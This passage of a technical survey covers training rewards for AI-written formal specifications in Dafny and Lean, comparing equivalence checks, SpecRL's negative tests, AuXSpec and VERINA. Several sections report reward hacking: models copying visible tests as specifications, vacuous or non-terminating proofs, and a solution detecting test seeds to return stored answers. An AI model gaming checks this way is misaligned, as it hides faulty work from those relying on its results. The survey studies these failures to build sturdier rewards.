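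Equivalence is stricter than Re:Form's comparison because it also rules out specifications that are stronger than the reference. The theorem states that a program meets the generated specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the reference on all inputs. But if no program can meet the reference, it is equivalent to any other specification that no program can meet. Sosso and colleagues found two problems where Claude had proved this kind of empty equivalence. They suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each one.

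In 2025, Thakur and colleagues found that the best system proved equivalence for 3 of the 161 problems, and no system solved more than one end to end. Sosso and colleagues used newer models with better tools and more time. The table shows how many problems each solved in at least one run. A specification counts as valid if the system, after attempting the proof, judged it an acceptable reading of the description.

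| Model | Valid, of 161 | Proved equivalent, of 161 | Valid, of the 80 with a sound reference | Proved equivalent, of those 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 | 78 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 73 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 63 | 44 |

Claude had one more run than the others. Its best end-to-end result was 59 problems. Stronger models have come out since, so higher scores are probably possible now.

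A specification can be valid without being equivalent to the reference, so a reward based on equivalence can reject valid specifications. On Claude's first run, 102 specifications had no proof of equivalence, and Claude judged 88 of them to be valid. Of those 88, 66 conflicted with a flawed reference, and 22 were defensible readings that differed from the reference. A reward based on equivalence would have treated all 88 as failures. The judgements of validity are Claude's own, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work and found its reasoning reliable.

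Different readings of a description were hard to eliminate, and most concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covers, such as the empty array for Max. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all admissible readings of 105 problems, it produced 290 specifications, but only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

Re:Form's one-way comparison would be less strict in some of these cases. Of the 22 differing readings in Claude's first run, 15 were stronger than the reference and should pass. The share that passes depends on the model, though. Of GPT-5.4's differing readings, 12 were weaker than the reference and 4 were stronger.

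### Mostly testing in VERINA

Ye and colleagues compare a generated specification with a reference by checking four implications. Two are Re:Form's, and the other two are their converses. The converses require that the generated precondition imply the reference precondition and that, on inputs the reference allows, the reference postcondition imply the generated one. All four together require the two specifications to allow the same inputs and, for those inputs, to accept the same outputs.

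A language model first tries to prove each implication in Lean. If it finds no proof, the evaluation uses test cases instead, with a median of 5 correct and 12 incorrect cases per problem. For a method that removes the element at index k, the correct precondition is that k is less than the array's length. For an array of five elements, a generated precondition that k is less than the length minus one fails because it excludes k = 4, and one that allows k to equal the length fails because it accepts k = 5. When Lean cannot evaluate a condition directly on a test case, it searches for a counterexample with up to 1,000 generated values.

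Testing accounted for nearly all acceptances. The provers confirmed fewer than 4% of the generated specifications as equivalent to the reference, while testing accepted 51.0% of those by o4-mini and 41.6% of those by Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ye and colleagues inspected 20 specifications that had passed the tests without a proof, and all 20 were correct, though with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The best model in their 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's o3, wrote an acceptable specification 52.3% of the time. The CLEVER results suggest that newer models would do better and that provers could now settle many more cases.

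Ye and colleagues also object that a developer who already has a correct reference has little use for another specification. This is a fair criticism of a test that assumes a reference, but it applies less to a training reward. Training needs references only for its practice problems, and the hope is that the model will then write strong specifications for problems without references.

### What changes when the model also writes the code?

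The chain B(P) ⊆ B(S) ⊆ B(R) still holds if the model writes the program P as well as the specification S. It guarantees that the program meets the reference, since any output that satisfies the generated specification also satisfies the reference on the inputs that the reference allows. The model therefore can't get a wrong program accepted by writing a weak specification for it. CLEVER and VERINA provide the same guarantee more directly, by requiring a proof that the code meets the reference.

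However, the guarantee is only as good as the reference, and a weak reference does more harm when the model also writes the code. Suppose the reference for Max contains only the upper bound. With the code fixed, the worst outcome is a weak specification of a correct program. If the model writes the code too, its program can return the *sum* of the elements, which is at least as large as each element because they are natural numbers. The program verifies and the specification passes the comparison, but the program returns 14 for [3,1,4,1,5] instead of 5.

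The contradictory postcondition can also pass verification when the model writes its own code. Verification rejected it for Max because Max always returns a value. But a model could write a loop that never ends, and such a program satisfies any postcondition because it never produces an output that could violate it. A reward for the joint task would therefore have to forbid `decreases *`, which permits such loops, as well as `assume`.

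In their audit, Sosso and colleagues also had each model write a program and prove it against its own specification, which gives some idea of how models behave on the joint task. Over two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 154 of the 161 problems, GPT-5.4 on 155 and Kimi K2.5 on 140. When the specification also had to be valid, the counts were 151, 142 and 118. Claude's proofs therefore rarely relied on a bad specification, but about 16% of Kimi's did. The audit did not reward the models for passing, so these figures do not measure how far training on the verifier's verdict would widen the gap between the two counts.

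## How can input–output tests measure what a specification rules out?

The comparison reward gives no credit for getting part of the way to the reference and no extra credit for going beyond it. Huang and colleagues tried a graded alternative called SpecRL. It runs the program on some inputs, changes the outputs to make them wrong, and rewards a verified specification according to the share of these wrong outputs it rejects. As in Re:Form, the code is fixed, and the model writes only the specification and auxiliary annotations.

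A *negative test* is an input paired with a wrong output (Huang and colleagues call it a "spectest"). A specification's *rejection rate*, which they call "completeness", is the share of negative tests that it rejects.

### Building the tests

Huang and colleagues build the tests once, before training, from programs that already have a specification. They choose one method in each program and turn its specification into a predicate, a function that returns true or false. For the weak specification of Max, written for a sequence to keep it short, the predicate is:

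```
predicate SpecCheck(xs: seq<nat>, m: int)
{
  |xs| > 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < |xs| ==> xs[j] <= m
}
```

This is the earlier implication, Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y), in executable form. A program stays in the dataset only if its predicate compiles, because the tests have to run the predicate.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then proposes inputs meant to exercise different paths through the code, including boundary cases and cases that the existing precondition excludes. SpecRL runs the method on each input and records the output, rather than having the model predict it. If a run fails, the model has up to three rounds to revise the input. Next, the model suggests wrong outputs for each input, aiming for values that a weak specification might accept, such as a result that is off by one.

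Finally, SpecRL runs the predicate on the altered pairs. A low rejection rate is a good sign at this stage, because each test that the existing specification accepts exposes a gap in it. A high rate is ambiguous, since the specification may be strong or the tests may be too easy. GPT-5.1 therefore reviews the specification and the tests and describes any wrong behaviour the specification might still accept. SpecRL adds these descriptions to the prompts for another round of test writing.

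SpecRL runs the code to obtain the outputs, so a language model's mistake can produce a useless test but not one that contradicts the code. This avoids a common source of error. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write extra tests for software-repair tasks, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference fix.

During training, the model receives the program without annotations and never sees the tests, which influence it only through the reward. It cannot earn credit by adding a false clause that rejects a tested output, because the specification must verify first. For example, `ensures m != 100` would reject one of the tests below, but its proof would fail because Max returns 100 for [100].

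### Four tests for Max

Huang and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four tests for Max. The table compares the weak specification above with a stronger one, which covers all arrays and also requires m to be an element of the array unless the array is empty.

| Negative test | Upper bound; non-empty arrays | Upper bound and membership; all arrays |
|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] → 14 (the sum) | accepts | rejects |
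| [3,1,4,1,5] → 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] → 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] → 99 | accepts | accepts |
| Rejection rate | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The stronger specification still lacks the clause that m is -1 for an empty array. Adding it brings the score to 4/4.

The last test also shows how the method detects preconditions that are too narrow. A specification that excludes an input accepts every output for it, so it cannot reject any negative test with that input. The earlier specification that required x to divide 100 exactly would therefore lose credit if the tests included an input such as x = 3.

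The graded score helps most when no attempt reaches the full specification. SpecRL gives 0.2 for an answer that compiles, 0.5 for one that also verifies, and up to 1 depending on the rejection rate. Suppose the model makes four attempts at Max:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, but every clause ends in `\|\| true` | 0.5 | -0.21 |
| Verified upper bound, non-empty arrays | 0.625 | +0.31 |
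| Verified upper bound and membership, all arrays | 0.875 | +1.34 |
| Full specification, but the proof lacks an invariant | 0.2 | -1.44 |

The first three attempts would have earned the same reward under a pass-or-fail comparison with the full specification. Here, training favours the strongest of the three and discourages the disguised vacuous one. It still discourages the fourth attempt the most, even though that attempt has the best specification.

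### When the altered output is correct

The method assumes that the code is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same output for a given input. Any other output is therefore wrong relative to the code, but it may still be acceptable to the user.

For example, the earlier request was for *a* position of the largest element. If the code always picks the first, it returns 0 for [5,2,5], and a negative test with the output 2 penalises a specification that accepts either position.

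Inputs outside the precondition can cause a similar problem. A sensible specification of binary search requires a sorted array, but the code still returns something for an unsorted one, and SpecRL can build a negative test from that result. The specification allows any output for an unsorted array, so it loses credit for not describing behaviour that nobody should rely on.

A more serious difficulty in the joint task is that the code may be wrong. The faulty Max that stops one element early returns 4 for [3,1,4,1,5], so the correct answer, 5, could become a negative test. The reward would then favour a specification that rejects the correct answer. Tests built from a trusted program for the same task would avoid this and would work with any code the model wrote. But they require a trusted program for each training problem, much as the comparison reward requires a reference specification.

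### What the test reward did in training

Huang and colleagues built tests for 4,663 of the translated Python programs from Re:Form and split them between training and validation. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, starting from the versions that Yan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Dafny. As a baseline, they rebuilt the Re:Form reward within their own system. This baseline gives the same credit for compiling and verifying, but uses a pass-or-fail comparison against the reference instead of the tests. This is a fairly clean comparison of the two rewards, although a competing team's version of Re:Form may perform worse than the original.

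They tested the models on 232 programs from DafnyComp, the benchmark of chained LeetCode functions, which they had not used in training. Each model had eight tries per program. In the table, "before" means the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | Verified: before | Verified: comparison reward | Verified: test reward | Rejection rate: before | Rejection rate: comparison reward | Rejection rate: test reward |
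|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 19.7% | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 4.3% | 5.6% | 7.3% | 20.9% | 22.2% | 24.7% |
| 3 billion | 9.1% | 12.1% | 13.4% | 20.2% | 20.3% | 25.2% |
| 7 billion | 11.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% | 21.4% | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The gains in the paper's abstract, 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in completeness for the 7-billion-parameter model, are relative. In absolute terms, the share of programs verified in eight tries rose from 11.21% to 16.81% (from 26 programs to 39), and the rejection rate rose from 21.35% to 27.00%. On a single try, verification rose from 5.44% to 10.40% and the rejection rate from 18.15% to 24.30%.

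With the comparison reward, the same model reached 33 programs, six fewer than with the test reward. That difference could easily be chance, but the test reward did better at all four model sizes. It also did at least as well at every size by the comparison reward's own criterion, which is whether the specification is provably at least as strong as the reference. With eight tries, the 7-billion-parameter model met that criterion for 21 programs after training on tests, 18 after training on the comparison, and 15 before either kind of training. These counts are small, but they suggest that the models learned something more general than how to reject one style of test.

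Huang and colleagues attribute the rise in verification to stronger specifications for called methods, which help Dafny verify the callers. This is plausible for chained functions, but it probably explains only a little of the gain, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model verified almost as many programs when the reward did not include the tests.

### What the rejection rate includes

The rejection rates in the table are hard to interpret because the evaluation and training use different scoring rules. During training, only verified specifications earn credit for rejecting tests, but the evaluation counts every specification that compiles, whether or not it verifies, and gives zero to answers that do not compile.

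Unverified specifications must account for much of the average of 24.3. Dafny verified 10.40% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on a single try. Even if all of those rejected every test, they would contribute only 10.4 points, so at least 13.9 points came from specifications that Dafny had not verified. Some of these may be true and lack only an invariant, but others may be false and still score very well. For example, the contradictory postcondition `m > 5 && m < 3` would have a perfect rejection rate on Max.

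The average also rises when more answers compile. The share of the model's answers that compiled rose from 67.0% before reinforcement learning to 78.5% after training on tests. Dividing the single-try rejection rate by these shares gives an average of 27.1% per compiling answer before training and 31.0% after. Roughly half of the 6-point gain therefore comes from more answers compiling, and the rest from more rejections per compiling answer. With the comparison reward, the average per compiling answer fell to 22.5%, so the test reward's advantage over the comparison reward isn't a side effect of compilation.

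This also affects the comparison with larger models. GPT-5.1 verified 53 of the 232 programs in eight tries, compared with 39 for the trained 7-billion-parameter model, but its rejection rate was slightly lower (26.33% against 27.00%). Huang and colleagues conclude that their model writes the strongest specifications overall. That could hold across all compiling specifications but not among the verified ones, which are the ones a programmer could use. The share of answers that both verify and reject every test would be a better measure.

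### The findItem case

The method `findItem` shows more directly how the two rewards differ. It reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its output is true or false, so each input has only one possible wrong output, and the quality of the tests depends entirely on the inputs.

Huang and colleagues generated eight tests. In two, the item is absent and the altered output is true. In the other six, the item is present and the altered output is false. The item comes first in the list in three of those six and later in the other three.

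The reference specification is the one-way implication described earlier, which constrains the method only when it returns true. It rejects the two tests in which the method wrongly returns true, accepts the other six, and scores 2/8.

The model trained with the comparison reward added a condition in the other direction, but only for the first item. Its addition amounts to this:

```
  ensures |items| > 0 && items[0].name == name ==> found
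```

This rejects the three tests in which the item comes first, which brings the score to 5/8. The specification is already stronger than the reference, so improving it further would not have raised the comparison reward.

The model trained on tests wrote the complete condition:

```
  ensures found <==> exists i :: 0 <= i < |items| && items[i].name == name
```

It rejects all eight. The test reward increases from each of the three specifications to the next, so training can keep improving the specification after it surpasses the reference.

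The scores also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Without the three tests that place the item later in the list, the second specification would have scored 5/5, and the test reward would not have favored the third any more than the comparison reward did.

### Costs and lost programs

SpecRL is fairly cheap. Huang and colleagues report about $250 in API fees, or roughly five cents per program in the final dataset, and 3,160 GPU-hours. They build each set of tests once and reuse it for every answer the model writes for that program.

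A larger drawback is that most programs drop out. The pipeline kept 4,663 of 15,906 valid programs, or 29%. Requiring a runnable predicate removed 17.0%, mostly because the predicate referred to names that Dafny could not resolve. That accounts for at most a quarter of the losses. The rest dropped out at other stages, because a program also needs a suitable method to test and a working set of tests.

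Some specifications cannot run. One that makes a claim about *every* integer would require infinitely many checks. Others use ghost functions, which Dafny uses only for verification and removes when it compiles the program. These caused few of the losses here, but the programs were mostly simple translations from Python. They could matter more for larger verified systems, where specifications often describe an abstract state that the compiled program never stores. A reward that can score only runnable specifications might also teach a model to avoid ghost functions where they would be useful.

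Alternatively, the verifier can check each negative test by proof. It assumes the input and the wrong output, then tries to prove that the specification is false for that pair. Lahiri's 2024 paper proposed this kind of check for evaluating specifications. The check does not require the specification to be executable, and on the four Max tests it gives the weak specification the same score, 1/4.

Huang and colleagues rejected checking by proof for training partly because it took 8 times as long, averaging 7.7 seconds per program instead of just under 1. That average covers only ten programs, five from each of two datasets. Proof took 14 times as long on the programs from DafnyComp but only about twice as long (1.96 times) on the kind used for training, so the slowdown in these training runs would have been closer to twofold. A more basic problem is that the solver can fail to prove a true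 statement, so a strong specification might lose credit for tests that it does reject. Checking by proof still seems worthwhile as a fallback for specifications that cannot run.

### Gaps in the tests

A finite set of tests can always miss something. The following specification of Max rejects all four tests in the earlier table:

```
  ensures xs.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
  ensures xs.Length > 0 ==> m in xs[..] && m >= xs[xs.Length - 1]
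```

The specification requires m to be an element at least as large as the *last* one. The maximum always satisfies this, so a program that returns it can be verified against the specification. For [3,1,4,1,5], the specification accepts only 5, because the last element is also the largest. For [5,1], it also accepts 1, so a test with that input would expose the fault if someone thought to include it.

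Ordinary code training has a similar problem, because tests that miss a bug reward incorrect programs. Rajan found such gaps in widely used test suites. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests with a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 11 of 49 tasks. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on about 28.

Rajan also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding model. A language-model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong. One detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

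How much such gaps harm training depends on the kind of error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that a model could learn to trigger did more damage. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python code with an invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When it accepted answers that were merely close to the correct one, the models stopped improving early, because within about 50 steps nearly every answer earned the reward and there was little left to learn from. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

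Natural gaps in a real test suite turned out to be much less harmful in an experiment by Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. One group of models trained on short Python problems with about three tests each. The other trained on the same problems with about 105 different tests each. For the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new problems, however, the models trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better, and the analysis ruled out a gap larger than about 0.75 points. About half of the programs that the weak tests had wrongly accepted contained real bugs. (The others had failed the extra tests for different reasons, such as faults in those tests.)

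Zhang found no sign that the models learned to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests did not grow, even in 800-step runs with two other small models. Untrained models also made the same kinds of mistakes. But neither group of 1.5-billion-parameter models improved by more than about 3 points on new problems, so better tests had little chance to make a difference.

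Better tests did help a larger model on harder problems. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on competitive programming problems. Replacing the tests with more discriminating ones raised its LiveCodeBench score from 65.41 to 67.84, and adding partial credit for passing some tests raised it to 68.39.

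*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that better tests gave a 32-billion-parameter model a clear advantage. But the new tests were especially good at accepting correct programs that the old ones had rejected, so the benefit may not have come mainly from catching more incorrect programs.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of this kind and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. In their account, the gaps in Zhang's experiment did little harm because the models could not reliably exploit them for reward. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

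By this standard, gaps in negative tests look more dangerous than the gaps in Zhang's experiment. Dropping a clause works on almost any program and makes the proof easier, whereas a bug that gets past the tests on one Python problem is usually of no use on the next. If the tests seldom cover empty inputs, for instance, a model could learn to leave out the empty case everywhere. Specifications would probably plateau once they were strong enough to reject the usual tests, as with the nearly correct arithmetic answers. A collapse seems less likely, because the tests would still reward the clauses they cover.

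Such a plateau would not show up in the training reward, so detecting it would take a separate set of tests. Zhang used a similar check before training, sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counting how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted fairly well which problems would reward faulty programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). The equivalent for SpecRL would be to sample specifications that verify and reject all the training tests, then score them on tests written by a different model.

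Zhang and colleagues' method for improving their tests could also help close the gaps. They collected programs that passed some of the existing tests but not all, then asked a language model for inputs on which at least one of these programs would fail. SpecRL similarly uses GPT-5.1 to look for weaknesses in the existing specification, but a trained model's specifications may have different gaps. Repeating the search on the model's own highest-scoring specifications during training would aim the new tests at the clauses it had learned to omit.

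## How can tests reward a specification written from a problem description?

In SpecRL, the verifier rejected any specification that contradicted the code. A model that writes a specification from a description alone has no such check, so its reward needs tests of correct behaviour as well as negative tests.

For AuXSpec, Wang and colleagues obtain the correct outputs from a reference solution, an existing program for the same problem that the model does not see when it writes the specification. They use four kinds of test:

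| Test | A faithful specification | Fault that the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | allows it | the precondition is too narrow |
| Invalid input | excludes it | the precondition is too broad |
| Valid input with its correct output | accepts the pair | the postcondition rejects correct outputs |
| Valid input with a wrong output | rejects the pair | the postcondition is too weak |

Unlike the faults in earlier sections, a precondition that is too broad cannot help a wrong program pass. It makes the specification stronger, because the program has to handle more inputs. But it can stop a correct program from verifying. For example, an ordinary binary search would not meet a specification that also covered unsorted arrays.

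### Turning each test into a theorem

SpecRL converted Dafny specifications into functions that it could run on the tests. This is often impossible in Lean, where a postcondition is usually a *proposition*, a statement to prove or disprove, rather than a function that returns true or false. Lean can evaluate a proposition on particular values only if it has a procedure for deciding it. It has one for "every element of this list is at most 5", because it can go through the list, but not for "some integer n satisfies this equation", because a search through all the integers might never end.

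Lahiri's symbolic testing avoids running the specification. It replaces the body of the method with a single test and asks the verifier for a proof. For Max, the check of one correct output looks roughly like this in Dafny:

```
method MaxTest(xs: seq<nat>) returns (m: int)
  ensures m in xs && forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= m
{
  assume {:axiom} xs == [3, 1, 4, 1, 5];
  m := 5;
}
```

If the proof passes, the specification accepts 5 for this array. To test a wrong output, Lahiri changes the last line to, for example, `m := 6` and counts a failed proof as a rejection. The solver can fail to prove a true statement, but Lahiri argues that a failure here is strong evidence that the specification rejects the wrong output, because the solver has already proved the same statement for the correct output and only one value has changed.

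Lahiri tried this on 64 Dafny specifications that people had labelled as strong, weak or wrong, with three tests each and up to five wrong outputs per test. With a few exceptions, the specifications labelled strong rejected more than 66% of the wrong outputs and those labelled weak rejected fewer. Some of the exceptions were labelling errors. For example, one specification for the largest difference between two elements of a list was labelled strong but gave only an upper bound, the same fault as in the weak Max. Some tests were also wrong, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

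Proofs about particular values can be surprisingly hard. To prove that 97 is prime, the solver has to rule out every possible divisor up to 96, but it normally applies a "for all" statement to only a few values. For a recursive function that counts the true values in an array, it has to unfold the definition once per element, and Dafny limits how far it unfolds. Running a short loop would settle either test almost instantly. The difficulty matters more in training than in evaluation, because computing the reward requires checking several tests on each of hundreds of thousands of attempts.

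### A statement to prove and a check to run

AuXSpec has the model write the postcondition twice. The *declarative* version defines what a correct output is, and the *executable* version returns true or false. A theorem states that the two agree on every valid input. If the theorem holds, the result of running a test on the executable version also applies to the declarative one.

One of the project's examples is a LeetCode problem. Given a list of non-negative integers and a positive integer k, the program must decide whether some run of at least two neighbouring elements has a sum that is a multiple of k. Simplified, the Lean specification is:

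```
def spec (nums : List Int) (k : Nat) (result : Bool) : Prop :=
  result = true ↔ ∃ (i j : Nat) (n : Int),
    i + 2 ≤ j ∧ j ≤ nums.length ∧
    ((nums.drop i).take (j - i)).sum = n * k

def check (nums : List Int) (k : Nat) (result : Bool) : Bool :=
  decide (result = true ↔
    ∃ i < nums.length + 1, ∃ j < nums.length + 1,
      i + 2 ≤ j ∧ (k : Int) ∣ ((nums.drop i).take (j - i)).sum)

theorem check_iff_spec (h : isValidInput nums k) :
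  check nums k result ↔ spec nums k result
```

Here i and j mark where the run starts and ends. The declarative version, `spec`, requires the sum to equal n times k for some integer n. Lean cannot run it, because i, j and n range over infinitely many numbers. The executable version, `check`, limits i and j to the length of the list and replaces the search for n with a test of whether k divides the sum.

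The file also contains the tests, one of each kind here:

```
#guard isValidInput [23, 2, 4, 6, 7] 6       -- valid input
#guard !(isValidInput [] 1)                  -- invalid input
#guard check [23, 2, 4, 6, 7] 6 true         -- correct output
#guard !(check [23, 2, 4, 6, 7] 6 false)     -- wrong output
```

The answer for this list is true, because 2 + 4 = 6. Compilation fails if any `#guard` line is false.

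A harder case is [23, 2, 6, 4, 7] with k = 13, where the answer is false. Proving this from the declarative version means ruling out every choice of i, j and n. The executable version requires checking only ten runs, and none of their sums is divisible by 13.

In the original file, the model proves that the bounded condition is equivalent to the unbounded one, and Lean derives the executable version from that proof, so the two versions agree by construction. This worked for 35.5% of the 3,037 LeetCode problems that Wang and colleagues converted with the help of larger models. For the others, a model wrote the executable version separately, and the theorem that the two versions agree needed its own proof, with a median length of 112 lines.

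Wang and colleagues do not require that proof during training, since an AI agent typically took about eight minutes to prove one of the separate versions. The trained model states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. As a result, the tests provide no direct evidence about the declarative version, which a proof of the program's correctness would normally use.

### The model can see the tests

Each LeetCode problem has nine test cases, fixed in advance: three valid inputs with their correct outputs, three invalid inputs and three wrong outputs. A language model proposes the wrong outputs to expose particular flaws in a specification. For instance, it may propose an achievable answer that isn't the best, to catch a specification that doesn't require the best one. Wang and colleagues keep a wrong output only if it differs from the reference solution's output for that input by more than the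 order of its elements.

This filter assumes that each input has one correct answer. For sites other than LeetCode, Wang and colleagues excluded problems with several acceptable answers, which removed 184 of 4,314 Codeforces problems. The trained models therefore had little practice at writing specifications that accept more than one output, such as one that accepts any position where the largest element occurs.

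The model sees all nine test cases in its prompt, including the wrong outputs, whereas SpecRL kept its tests hidden. Visible tests help to explain an ambiguous description, but they are a poor check on whether the model has understood it. For Max, this postcondition would pass any test that uses the array shown:

```
xs = [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] → m = 5
```

For every other array it accepts anything. A few more lines of the same kind would cover the remaining tests.

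The negative tests also caught very little when the larger models wrote the LeetCode specifications with access to the tests. Of 3,276 candidate specifications, 8 failed only because they allowed an invalid input. Of 3,195 executable postconditions, 4 failed only because they accepted a wrong output. The models may have been good at specifying these problems, or they may have adjusted their answers to fit the tests.

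The eight failures came from five problems. In four of those problems, the input labeled "invalid" was valid. The models changed the precondition to exclude it, so the faulty tests made those specifications worse.

### What training achieved

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,000 worked examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 13,637 tasks from 8,579 other problems. In 8,281 of these tasks, the model writes a specification from a description. In the rest, it writes a program for a given specification, and tests check the program. No task requires the model to write both, and the reward never depends on a proof that a program meets its specification. The results below therefore come from models that had no incentive to drop clauses that are hard to prove.

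The main test set contains 300 LeetCode problems held out of training. To succeed, a specification must compile, pass the visible tests and satisfy several language-model judges. Reinforcement learning raised first-try success from 18.7% to 65.7% for the 27-billion-parameter model, and from 10.1% to 58.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

Some of this gain comes from the model writing Lean that compiles more often. While the larger model was training, the share of its attempts that failed to compile fell from 49.0% in the first 40 steps to 15.5% in the last 40. Reinforcement learning also expanded the set of problems the model solved, beyond making its occasional successes more frequent. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the final 27B model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model never solved, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the final model never did.

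Wang and colleagues also tested the models on VERINA, a benchmark from Ye and colleagues that includes human-written reference specifications and its own test cases. VERINA's prompts contain no tests by default. The table shows first-try success with and without tests in the prompt. "Before" means before any of the project's training.

| Model | AuXSpec's 300 problems | VERINA, no tests in the prompt | VERINA, tests in the prompt |
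|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 0.2% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 58.6% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before | 4.5% | 7.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after | 65.7% | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 42.1% | 85.1% |

The middle column is the best evidence that the training worked. A model cannot fit its specification to tests it has not seen, and VERINA's scoring does not use the judges from training. The trained 27B model still beats Claude Opus 5 by about seven points there, so its lead on AuXSpec's own problems does not come only from learning to satisfy AuXSpec's judges.

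The last column is harder to interpret because, when the prompt includes tests, at least some of them seem to be the ones used for scoring. Wang and colleagues write that VERINA scores specifications on tests absent from the prompt, which is true of the default prompts. In one experiment, described below, specifications that merely repeated the tests in the prompt scored very well. The tests could therefore have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 42.1% to 85.1% by clarifying ambiguous descriptions, by letting the model fit its answers to the tests, or both.

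### What the audits found

One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, checked all 300 test problems against their descriptions and corrected 21 of them. A later attempt to prove the reference programs correct exposed an error in one more. Across the 22 problems, 10 errors were in the postcondition, 10 in the program and 3 in the precondition.

Reading and proving caught different mistakes. The reviewer found the nine misunderstandings mentioned earlier, which the agreement proofs could not catch because both postconditions shared them. But the reviewer missed an error in a declarative postcondition of this form:

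```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

Lean parses this as `∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B`, although it looks like a claim that A and B are equivalent at every position below n. When i is n or more, the part in parentheses is automatically true, so B must hold at positions that do not exist. The postcondition therefore rejected every output. The tests missed the error because they ran only the executable version. A failed attempt to prove the agreement theorem revealed it.

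Such disagreements were rare. For each trained model, Wang and colleagues took one accepted specification per problem and tried to prove the two versions equivalent. They succeeded for 497 of 501, or 99.2%. Leaving the proof out of the reward therefore seems to have done little harm here.

Two of the researchers also reviewed 100 accepted specifications, 50 from each trained model, without knowing which model had written them. They confirmed 90 as faithful. The other 10 had correct postconditions, but their preconditions allowed inputs that the description ruled out. For example, some omitted a limit on the values in a list or a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits.

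These errors would not cause a wrong program to be accepted, but a correct program might fail to verify without the missing guarantee. Wang and colleagues suggest the reward is partly responsible, because only a few tests check the precondition and the judges do not compare it with the stated limits.

The audit also narrows the lead over Claude Opus 5 on AuXSpec's own problems. The reviewers confirmed 43 of the 50 specifications from the 27B model. If the same share of the model's successful first attempts have faithful specifications, its true success rate is about 57% rather than 66%. The reviewers did not check Claude's specifications, some of which probably have similar faults.

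### How much depends on the judges?

For specifications, one judge compares the declarative postcondition with the description, another looks for differences between the two postconditions, and a third rejects specifications that compute the answer instead of stating a condition on it. The same kinds of judges filter the training data, contribute to the reward, and score the 300 test problems.

To test how much the judges matter, Wang and colleagues trained the 9B model without them in the reward. Its first-try success on AuXSpec's problems, still scored with the judges, rose from 10.1% to 35.8% after 100 steps, then fell to 20.0% by step 150, even though the tests accepted 84.7% of the specifications the model was writing in training by then. The model had learned to repeat the tests from its prompt as the specification. On VERINA, it scored 88.4% with tests in the prompt and 52.0% without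 them.

The judges could not replace the tests either. In another run, the reward used the judges but not the tests. After about 4,100 training problems, first-try success on specifications was 24.3%, compared with 34.9% for the full reward.

The judges seem much better at stopping this kind of cheating than at noticing subtle errors. When the larger models wrote the LeetCode specifications, each of the three judges rejected only 2% to 4% of the candidates that had passed their tests. The relevant judge had accepted every specification in which a mistake was later found, whether by people or through proofs. In one case the judge had named the defect on a first reading but accepted the specification on a second.

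The review of 100 accepted specifications is more reassuring because it found no faulty postconditions, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The review does not show how often the judges reject good specifications, since it covered only accepted ones.

### Proving each test in VeriSpecGen

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system that turns each test into a Lean proposition and tries to prove or disprove it automatically. If neither attempt succeeds, a language model judges that test.

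VeriSpecGen first splits the description into separate requirements and writes tests for each. Suppose the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties that makes 1 the correct answer for [1, 2]. If the specification also accepts 2, a test for the tie requirement fails, and the model repairs only the clause for that requirement. When all the tests pass, a model looks for new tests that the specification would fail.

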